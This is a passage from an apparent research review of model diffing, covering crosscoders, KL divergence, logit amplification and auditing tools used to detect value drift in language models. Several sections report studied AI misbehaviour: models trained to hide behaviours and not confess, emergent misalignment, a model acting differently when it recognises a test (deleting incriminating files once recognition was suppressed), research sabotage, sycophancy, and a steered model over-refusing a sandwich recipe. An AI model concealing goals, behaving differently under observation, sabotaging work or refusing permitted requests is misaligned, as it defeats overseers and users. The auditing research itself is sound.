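The gap here is the KL divergence between the hybrid with nothing added and the real chat model. The percentages in a column needn't add up to 100, because the effects of the two parts overlap. A much smaller diff-SAE with 2,304 features still closed 82% of the gap, so the diff-SAE's advantage doesn't come from a larger dictionary. The same post reports that a dictionary trained only on the base model gave no interpretable chat-specific features, though it lists several possible faults in that attempt.

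This is good evidence that diff-SAEs capture more of what changes a model's behaviour, but their features can be harder to relate to the old model. In the quarter-turn example, the difference between the two activations is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). A diff-SAE would represent this as a separate change, whereas a crosscoder could show that an old concept had turned. Subtraction also requires the two models' activations to have the same number of entries and roughly the same axes, so it suits a model and its successor better than two unrelated models.

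### Narrow fine-tuning and different architectures

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes only a few features, which contribute little to the total reconstruction error. An ordinary crosscoder can therefore ignore them at almost no cost. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that directly rewards predicting the difference:

delta loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_ref) − (predicted difference from non-shared features)‖²

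They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and exclude them from this prediction, so the other 80% must account for the difference. They have the reference model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then run both models over all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers contain traces of what it learned, so even general prompts produce informative differences.

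Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known unusual property. The references were mostly instruction-tuned models. For each organism, they took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms and checked whether changing them altered the planted behaviour. They found a relevant feature in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features, similar to the one Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used, succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five.

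One check against false discoveries compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. This test is easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data would better test whether the method flags ordinary training effects as important changes.

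The reference model may already have had some of the non-shared features. One organism had learned the false fact that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The reference model rejected this claim, but accepted it when the researchers strengthened the corresponding feature. Strengthening a feature for emergent misalignment also made the reference model misbehave. A label such as "non-shared" is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning activated an existing direction than that it created a new one.

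*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the case where the new model has a different architecture. Before training, its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B, and shared features. An exclusive feature's decoder for the other model is fixed at zero, so training doesn't push it to become a shared feature.

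On synthetic data with known answers, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than ordinary crosscoders did, but it usually produced more false positives too. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, it found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In another comparison, it found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers hadn't known to look for. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

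The researchers also used shared features to translate frozen value directions between models. They approximated a sycophancy direction from Llama with the closest shared features, then combined those features' Qwen decoders. Adding the resulting vector to Qwen's activations made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. A developer who changes architecture might therefore be able to keep some existing value directions, although steering a model is a weaker test than measuring drift accurately.

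The developer chooses the size of each exclusive section in advance, so the crosscoder will label some features exclusive even if the models hardly differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of these features don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method for initial screening. They also found in preliminary experiments that it can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned successor, because similar features can appear in both exclusive sections. The method is therefore more useful for comparing a model with its replacement than for tracking one model through post-training.

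### Traces on unrelated text

Detecting the effects of narrow fine-tuning may not require a learned dictionary. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations separately at each of the first five token positions. These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it.

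The researchers interpret these differences in two ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts the difference into the model's activations on a simple repetition prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the predicted tokens included "Culinary". The second adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice, it responded to a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

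The study covered 33 model organisms. An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of them. An agent with 50 prompts but without the results identified it in 39%.

Minder and colleagues could still read the traces when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with its pretrained base, even though the difference then included all of the original chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. In a test of five false facts in two model families, the traces were weaker, but the agent did about as well as before. Comparison with a pretrained base can therefore reveal a late, narrow stage of training even when it follows a much larger change.

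The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the same part of the reference model's activations. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

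Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces substantially, even with only one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model, so part of the reduction came from weaker training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces.

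This makes narrow model organisms poor stand-ins for a full post-training run. A method can succeed on them by detecting a constant bias toward one subject, which a diverse training run wouldn't leave. Kassem and colleagues used ten organisms of the same four kinds as these 33, and their crosscoder only matched simple activation differences on three kinds and did worse on the fourth. Its perfect score is therefore little evidence that it would detect a change like GPT-4o's sycophancy. The trait-space monitor of Nghiem and colleagues may have benefited from the same bias, since they also fine-tuned on narrow datasets. But they compared safe and dangerous advice on the same prompts, so the subject matter can't be the whole explanation.

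More realistic model organisms would be trained on examples of the planted behaviour mixed with plenty of unrelated data, as Minder and colleagues recommend. Researchers would then need to confirm that the model still learned the behaviour, because a method could otherwise fail only because the behaviour was absent.

### Losing the common scale

A frozen direction gives every checkpoint a score on the same scale. If a trait score is 2.0 in the reference model, 2.6 after SFT and 2.4 after RL, a developer can see that RL reversed part of the change. If a new crosscoder is trained for each pair of models, its features have a new order, directions and strengths, so someone must match them to the previous crosscoder's features before comparing scores.

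Even a perfect matching procedure would not remove the effects of chance in training the crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on the same Llama and Qwen models five times, with different random seeds or exclusive sections of different sizes, and found the American exceptionalism feature in only four of the runs. So if a feature is present in one checkpoint's crosscoder and missing from the next checkpoint's, the model may not have changed.

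Building a crosscoder for small models takes a modest amount of computation. Minder and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 2B takes ten hours on one A100 graphics processor, and that collecting each model's activations takes another eight hours on a faster H100. But this work must be repeated for every checkpoint, whereas projecting activations onto a frozen direction takes almost no extra computation.

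One way to restore a common scale is to train a single crosscoder on many checkpoints together. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) does this with snapshots from pretraining, which lets researchers follow the same feature as it emerges and changes. The approach suits a finished training run, when all the checkpoints are available. During a run, researchers would have to either retrain the crosscoder for each new checkpoint, which could change the earlier measurements, or keep the old dictionary, which might again lack new features.

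## The case for judging drift by outputs

A developer who retrains a crosscoder for every pair of checkpoints loses a common scale for measuring drift. Asking every checkpoint the same questions and grading the answers the same way preserves that scale, even if the architecture changes. Some researchers therefore think a frozen model is most useful as a source of outputs to compare against, and that activations are at best a supplement.

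The strongest argument for judging drift by outputs is that people care about a model's values because of what the model says and does. A shift in activations that never affects an output harms nobody. Researchers who study activations also depend on outputs to learn what a shift means. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on graded answers, and Anthropic had to suppress features and watch the model's behaviour to find out whether those features mattered. On this view, an internal measure is worth the extra effort only if it finds something that an easier check of outputs would miss, or finds it sooner.

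### KL divergence as a penalty and a measure

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' probabilities differ. If the reference model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the new model gives it qᵢ, then

KL(reference ‖ new) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero only if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Yes" and "No", and training changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5:

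KL(reference ‖ new) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

KL(new ‖ reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

Forward KL is large when the new model almost never produces an output that the reference model often produced, while reverse KL is large when the new model often produces one that the reference model almost never produced. Researchers average these values over many prompts.

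Many RL methods subtract β × KL(new ‖ reference) from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the penalty for the change in the example is about 0.026, so the change is a net gain only if it raises the average reward by more than that. Researchers can also use the frozen copy from the penalty calculation to measure drift after training.

A very small KL limits how much a model's average score can change. *TMS* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most about √(2 × KL). Here KL is measured over whole responses, and the limit applies only to the prompts used to measure it. A KL of 0.0002 therefore limits the change to about 0.02. But KL adds up over the tokens of a response. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 2. The limit is then 2, which is uninformative because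 the average can't change by more than 1.

KL also doesn't show what changed. A model that starts its answers with "Sure" instead of "Yes" can have a large KL and the same values as before.

### Whether KL predicts forgetting

The best-known evidence for KL as a drift measure concerns forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, some with SFT and some with GRPO, a common RL algorithm. They then tested these versions on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL versions forgot much less than the SFT versions. Forward KL, measured against the original instruction-tuned model and only on prompts from the new task, explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

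To compare KL with other predictors of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and measured how much it forgot about classifying images of clothing.

| Predictor | Share of variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

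When the network was trained on labels chosen to keep the KL as low as possible, it forgot even less than it did with RL. This is better evidence than a correlation because the KL was changed deliberately.

The table supports the sceptics, but less strongly than it appears to. The activation measures were plain distances, not value directions or features, and the network was tiny. Forgetting is also a change in outputs, which gives an output measure an advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 0.96 when it recommends KL for estimating forgetting, but the relevant figure for language models is 0.71.

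Even 0.71 may be too high. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, so KL explained about 27% of the variance. Part of the difference may come from pooling tasks on which KL has very different scales. Training Llama 3.2 1B on instruction-following with SFT produced a KL of 61 and lowered accuracy on other tasks by 26 points, while training it on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO produced a KL of 71 and slightly raised accuracy on other tasks. A developer therefore can't use one KL threshold for every kind of training.

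Other checks gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six models per comparison. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a clear link for models trained by trying random changes to the weights, but none for models trained with GRPO, perhaps because its KL penalty kept them close to where they started. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that adding a KL penalty to SFT can nearly eliminate forgetting.

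KL from the starting model is a reasonable warning that old skills may have suffered, and it separates RL from SFT well, but it's a poor guide to how much a particular model has forgotten. None of these studies tests whether it predicts a change in values, so a developer who wants to know about values has to read the model's answers.

### Measuring stances from SFT to preference training

Bhatia and colleagues did this for their Llama and Qwen models. They selected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Drift in a stance is its average probability at the end of a training stage minus that at the start. The reference is therefore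 the pretrained base for SFT and the SFT model for preference training.

GPT-4o's grading seems reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with its labels on 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same labels as GPT-4o to 93% of a much larger sample.

SFT moved models toward the most common stance in the training data. Among the WildChat conversations related to the 11 topics, 72% were neutral, and training on WildChat made models more neutral. In Alpaca, 67% of the related examples were supportive, and training on it made models more supportive. However, in a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that stopped discussing immigration even-handedly and began refusing to discuss it would show no drift on this measure.

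Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that ordinary preference training rarely changes them, which fits what Google DeepMind found for Gemini. But some exceptions are sizeable. On a popular preference dataset, two of the three methods tested raised support for climate action by 0.20 and 0.27, while SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration by only 0.15.

The three methods use the frozen SFT model differently:

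- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an RL method. It trains a reward model on the preference pairs and penalises KL from the SFT model.
- DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss compares the new model's probabilities with the SFT model's.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) doesn't use a reference at all. It makes the chosen response more probable than the rejected one by a set margin, after which there is little pressure to change further.

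To compare them, the researchers had another language model, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side or the other. The table gives the change in probability of the preferred stance on immigration for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Preferred stance | Starting from SFT on WildChat | Starting from SFT on Alpaca |
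|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| PPO | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.37 |
| DPO | Support | +0.53 | +0.28 |
| DPO | Oppose | +0.46 | +0.26 |
| SimPO | Support | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| SimPO | Oppose | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves the values set by SFT, and they credit its KL penalty. That is true of the WildChat model. Starting from the Alpaca model, PPO moved the model toward opposition further than DPO did, so a KL penalty doesn't by itself keep values in place. (The Alpaca figures need some caution, because the paper prints exactly the same magnitudes for a Qwen model, presumably by mistake.)

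The ranking of the methods is also less certain than it looks. The researchers used the recommended settings for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of the other two. Some of DPO's larger effect may come from this higher learning rate.

The study makes a good case for tracking drift by outputs. It shows which stance moved, in which stage and by how much, in units anyone can understand. Its main weakness is that somebody has to choose the topics first, which also caught OpenAI off guard with GPT-4o.

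### Amplifying the difference between two models

Sampling answers also misses rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a test with a few hundred answers will probably not include one. Logit diff amplification makes such behaviour more common by exaggerating whatever training changed. Logits are the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities, and the method samples each token from

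amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − reference logits)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and −1 gives the reference. Positive values go further in the direction training took. Suppose the logit for complying with a harmful request is 6 below the logit for refusing in the reference model, and 5 below it after training. The probability of complying has risen from 0.25% to 0.67%, a change that is easy to miss. With α at 3, the gap shrinks to 2 and the probability rises to 12%.

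The method comes from *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, the tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and the amplified model about once in 30. This test is more realistic than most emergent misalignment experiments, in which every training example is harmful.

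Goodfire also used the method early in a training run to look for behavior that would emerge later. RL on OLMo 2 1B eventually made the model comply with one mildly nasty request in 1 of 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, the model still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied in 1 of 25. This result comes from a single prompt.

Amplification can't show how common a behaviour is, since it is designed to exaggerate. The user also has to tune α, because too high a value makes the text incoherent. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical models and 20 for the OLMo run.

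Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using an earlier training snapshot and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, as references. In scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, amplification made it say more often, and earlier, that it was being tested. In one scenario only the amplified model said this, so the ordinary model's output probabilities may have contained signs of test recognition that were absent from its written answer.

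On other prompts, the amplified model was blunter, sometimes answering a user's factual error with "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this came from training against sycophancy, and that more of the same training might make the model rude. Amplification exposed the bluntness without anyone having to choose it as a trait beforehand, so the method partly avoids the problem of choosing topics.

### Using a language model to find the differences

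A developer can also ask a language model to read both models' answers and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an improved version of this approach with one based on an SAE, applying both to two models' answers to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts.

In the LLM-based method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a clustering step groups similar differences. The language model then summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". In the SAE-based method, a third model processes all the answers, and the researchers look for SAE features that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language model turns those features into hypotheses.

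Kempf and colleagues judged the hypotheses by five criteria:

- **Frequency:** the share of 500 new prompts on which the described behaviour appears.
- **Accuracy:** how often, when it appears, the hypothesis names the right model.
- **Interestingness:** a score from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models.
- **Abstraction:** a similar score for how general the description is.
- **Acceptance rate:** the share of hypotheses that a language model judge accepts on the original answers.

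Frequency and accuracy need to be reported separately. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. The behaviour appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts, and each time it came from the fine-tuned model. A combined score would hide how reliable this finding was.

Across three pairs of models, the LLM-based and SAE-based methods were about equal on frequency, accuracy and interestingness. The LLM-based hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. Google's preview of a new Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables than the stable version. The LLM-based method described this as presenting information in tables, while the SAE-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the LLM-based method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead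 of 496. A separate search using token-level KL found mostly formatting differences.

The study shows that an SAE is unnecessary for comparing text. The results don't count against frozen feature dictionaries, because the SAE was applied to another model's activations on the compared models' text, never to the compared models' own activations. The study also relies on language models as judges and can't show how many real differences both methods missed.

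*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of whether internal tools are worth using. The researchers gave 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

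Tools that use activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool added more than about two percentage points. SAEs helped substantially in one case, raising detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 of 16 runs, but the plain-text tool detected it in 15.

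This is good evidence that activations don't automatically help an auditor. But none of the tools compared the target with its frozen starting point. Minder and colleagues gave an agent the activation differences between a model and its reference, and that agent did far better than one that could only ask questions. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence, including SAE features that pointed directly to the hidden behaviour. A better agent might therefore do better with the same tools.

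A reference can also help when judging outputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that amplifies the logit differences between a model and a reference. The paper reports that this exposed hidden behaviours in the same 56 models about as well as a method that analyses the change in weights. Amplification worked even without the original model, using a reference that had been given a safety prompt instead.

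### What outputs can hide

Outputs show only the behaviour that the prompts bring out. Kempf and colleagues' comparison included a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female, and neither method discovered this. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal the assumption, and even then it rarely did. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it.

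*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to fine-tune 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. This makes the behaviour more visible in models that already have it than in those that don't. Training too many parameters removes the contrast, because every model learns the behaviour. The method also requires the auditor to suspect the right behaviour.

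Better prompts may not help if the model recognises them as a test. In scenarios Anthropic used to tempt models to misbehave, suppressing directions linked to test recognition made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave occasionally, though never more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when one of these directions was suppressed. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unspoken recognition contributed to the refusal.

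Recognition can't explain all of the improvement. In a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in only a few percent of trials even with the directions suppressed. A developer who compared only the two models' outputs would have correctly concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better, but would probably have overestimated the improvement.

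## Does post-training create features the base model lacks?

A dictionary learned from the base model is a complete reference only if post-training reuses the base model's features. Researchers who favour crosscoders expect post-training to add new features, while those who freeze a base dictionary expect it to add few, or few that matter.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "new" feature. A feature has a direction in activation space, a set of inputs that activate it, and an effect on later layers, and post-training could change any one of these without changing the others. Only a new direction can be missing from a base dictionary altogether. If an old direction starts to respond to harmful requests, the change is visible with the base dictionary. If an old direction gains a new effect, the dictionary still fits but its labels may mislead, as Anthropic found with Claude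 Mythos Preview.

### Old abilities that survive fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mostly with small transformers whose abilities they controlled. They trained one model to count letters in artificial strings, almost always the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that often or always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so it could succeed by counting "a" and adding one. It seems to have learned to do this. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. They call such a small addition a wrapper.

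They found similar persistence in models that write simple English stories. One model, fine-tuned to avoid plot twists, still put them in 44% of its stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, the share rose to 81%. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining went from 12% to 31% over the same number of steps.

This is good evidence that old abilities survive, but a frozen dictionary has to cover everything the model now uses, including the wrapper that fine-tuning added. Fine-tuning could also teach more than a wrapper. With a higher learning rate and strings that didn't always follow the pattern, the model learned to count "b" properly, even though "b" had made up only 0.1% of its pretraining examples of the task.

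Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, Llama 7B, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The model read a list of seven boxes and their contents, then had to name the object in one of them. The researchers identified 72 attention heads, components that move information between token positions, that together matched the full model's 66% accuracy. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82% on this task, and the same 72 heads alone reached 73% and 72% in those models.

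Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms, because the original heads recover at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. But the base model already had 80% of that accuracy, so the original heads account for only six or seven points of the 16-point improvement. The fine-tuned models' own circuits for this task had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Arithmetic training therefore strengthened the original mechanism and also brought in about 100 more heads, which existed in the base model but were not part of this mechanism.

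### Old directions that control new behaviour

Reasoning models often abandon a line of thought and try another, which researchers call backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for its origin by comparing the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned for reasoning. They ran both models on the same text, written by the reasoning model. For each model, they averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average activation.

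Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that reasoning training repurposed a representation that already existed.

The two directions had a cosine of 0.74, so the base direction captures about 55% of the other's squared length. It was also active throughout the text and did not reliably indicate backtracking. Ward and colleagues describe it as one part of a mostly unknown mechanism. A base dictionary might well include this direction, but nobody could have learned from the base model alone that it would come to control backtracking.

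OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is the best evidence that post-training reuses features related to values. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining documents. They applied it unchanged to the post-trained GPT-4o, before and after further fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then took 1,000 of the features whose activation rose most on 44 test prompts and strengthened each in turn to see whether the model misbehaved.

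They kept the ten features with the strongest effect. The most effective, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. The change in its activation also separated all the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the main comparison.

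In Wang and colleagues' study, a dictionary made before any post-training contained a feature that mattered after chat training and further fine-tuning. However, searching a base dictionary can only find base features, so the study can't show that fine-tuning added nothing else. Wang and colleagues also note that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require crosscoders.

More recent work supports their account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning amplified similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million documents from a pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

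Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether misalignment depends on persona directions that exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious, then extracted a small set of directions from the main differences in activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

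But the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have blocked the learning itself, not just the spread of that behaviour to other subjects. And the directions came from an instruction-tuned model, so earlier post-training could have created them.

### Fixed-SAE Track

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, developed a method that could in principle detect new features. Fixed-SAE Track trains one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all of its RL checkpoints, then freezes it and applies it to each checkpoint. A feature that emerges during RL can therefore have its own entry. As with other frozen dictionaries, drift is the change in a feature's mean activation ā, here from the starting model to the last checkpoint, T:

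Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

A new feature would start near zero and have a positive drift.

Pooling makes this a shared reference, closer to a crosscoder trained on many checkpoints than to a dictionary trained only on the base model. The main experiment also uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as its "base model", so any features that instruction training had already added count as old.

The main experiment used 13 checkpoints from 600 steps of RL on maths. The SAE covered layer 27 of a 28-layer model and had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once. Most of the change occurred in about ten features. RL amplified features for arithmetic operators, the edges of maths blocks and the start of new reasoning steps, and suppressed features for connecting phrases and for the objects and units in a problem.

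In separate dictionaries at five depths, the largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. The same paper lists larger drifts, from 0.11 to 0.81, for individual features, apparently also at layer 27, so the trend with depth is more informative than the absolute numbers.

The overlap between the features active before and after training, calculated like Galichin and colleagues' intersection ratio, fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.716 means they share about 83% of their features, so training replaced about 17%, not the roughly 28% that Du, Tang and colleagues describe.

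To test whether the amplified features matter, the researchers added the features' directions to the starting model's activations. They measured correctness and formatting separately because the RL reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper.

| | Correct, with wrapper | Correct, any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with added directions | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
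| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The added directions reproduced the effect of RL, which in this short run was mostly better formatting. The abstract says steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but in these figures it recovers slightly more than 100%. The table shows results for the best of four steering strengths. At the highest strength, the model got almost nothing right.

Improvements in reasoning were harder to reproduce. After 2,000 more steps of RL, accuracy counting answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers identified a small set of features that arithmetic seemed to depend on, and removing them from an RL-trained model cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Yet activating these features in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained from RL. Du, Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning requires a computation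 the model sustains as it writes, which a fixed shift along a few directions can't reproduce.

They also tested whether RL had made new solutions possible. They took 29 problems that a maths-specialised model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts per problem, the pre-RL model solved all 29. This suggests that RL made existing solutions more likely, although 64 attempts give the model many chances to reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

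None of this rules out new features. The SAE leaves 52% to 54% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the analysis could miss features there. The researchers also trained it on activations from the last token of each prompt, which may omit features that arise only while the model is generating text. And if a feature appeared only at the final checkpoint, it would be present in about a thirteenth of the training data, so learning it would do little to reduce the SAE's training loss. The researchers announce a synthetic benchmark to test whether RL can create features that are new by construction, but they don't give its design or results.

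### Evidence for new mechanisms

The chat-only features that remained after Minder and colleagues' corrections may be new, though some may be old features that now respond to different text. Other evidence comes from moving activations and directions between models. One such study, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared pretrained base models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with their post-trained versions.

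Du, Li and colleagues copied activations for true statements into a model that was judging false ones, to see whether its verdict would change. Copying from the base model to the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. The failures could also mean that post-training re-encoded old information in a form the base model can't use.

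The base and post-trained models had similar directions for truthfulness, and these worked in both models. The post-trained model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, but the base model's refusal direction had little effect in the post-trained model. The base model's later layers could apparently already turn the right activation into a refusal, and post-training taught the model to produce that activation in response to harmful requests. For backtracking, the base model's direction worked only in the post-trained model, so the direction already existed and post-training gave it a new effect.

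The way a model learns to refuse also affects the mechanism it ends up with. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the pretrained bases of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways:

- ordinary SFT
- SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe
- ORPO, a form of preference training that doesn't use a reference model.

SFT, ORPO and reasoning-based SFT each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. In every model, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the reasoning-based SFT direction.

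Nguyen and colleagues then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after ordinary SFT was an attention head that reduced refusal. After reasoning-based SFT, it was a feed-forward block (which processes each token position separately) that strongly promoted refusal. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect evenly over many components, while reasoning-based SFT concentrated it in a few feed-forward blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effect under all three methods, so the contrast between methods was weaker.

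The researchers attribute these differences to the training method, not just the data. But both kinds of SFT use the same loss function and differ only in the text of the responses, and ORPO used different prompts. The researchers also kept the random seed fixed, so we can't tell how much two runs of the same method would differ.

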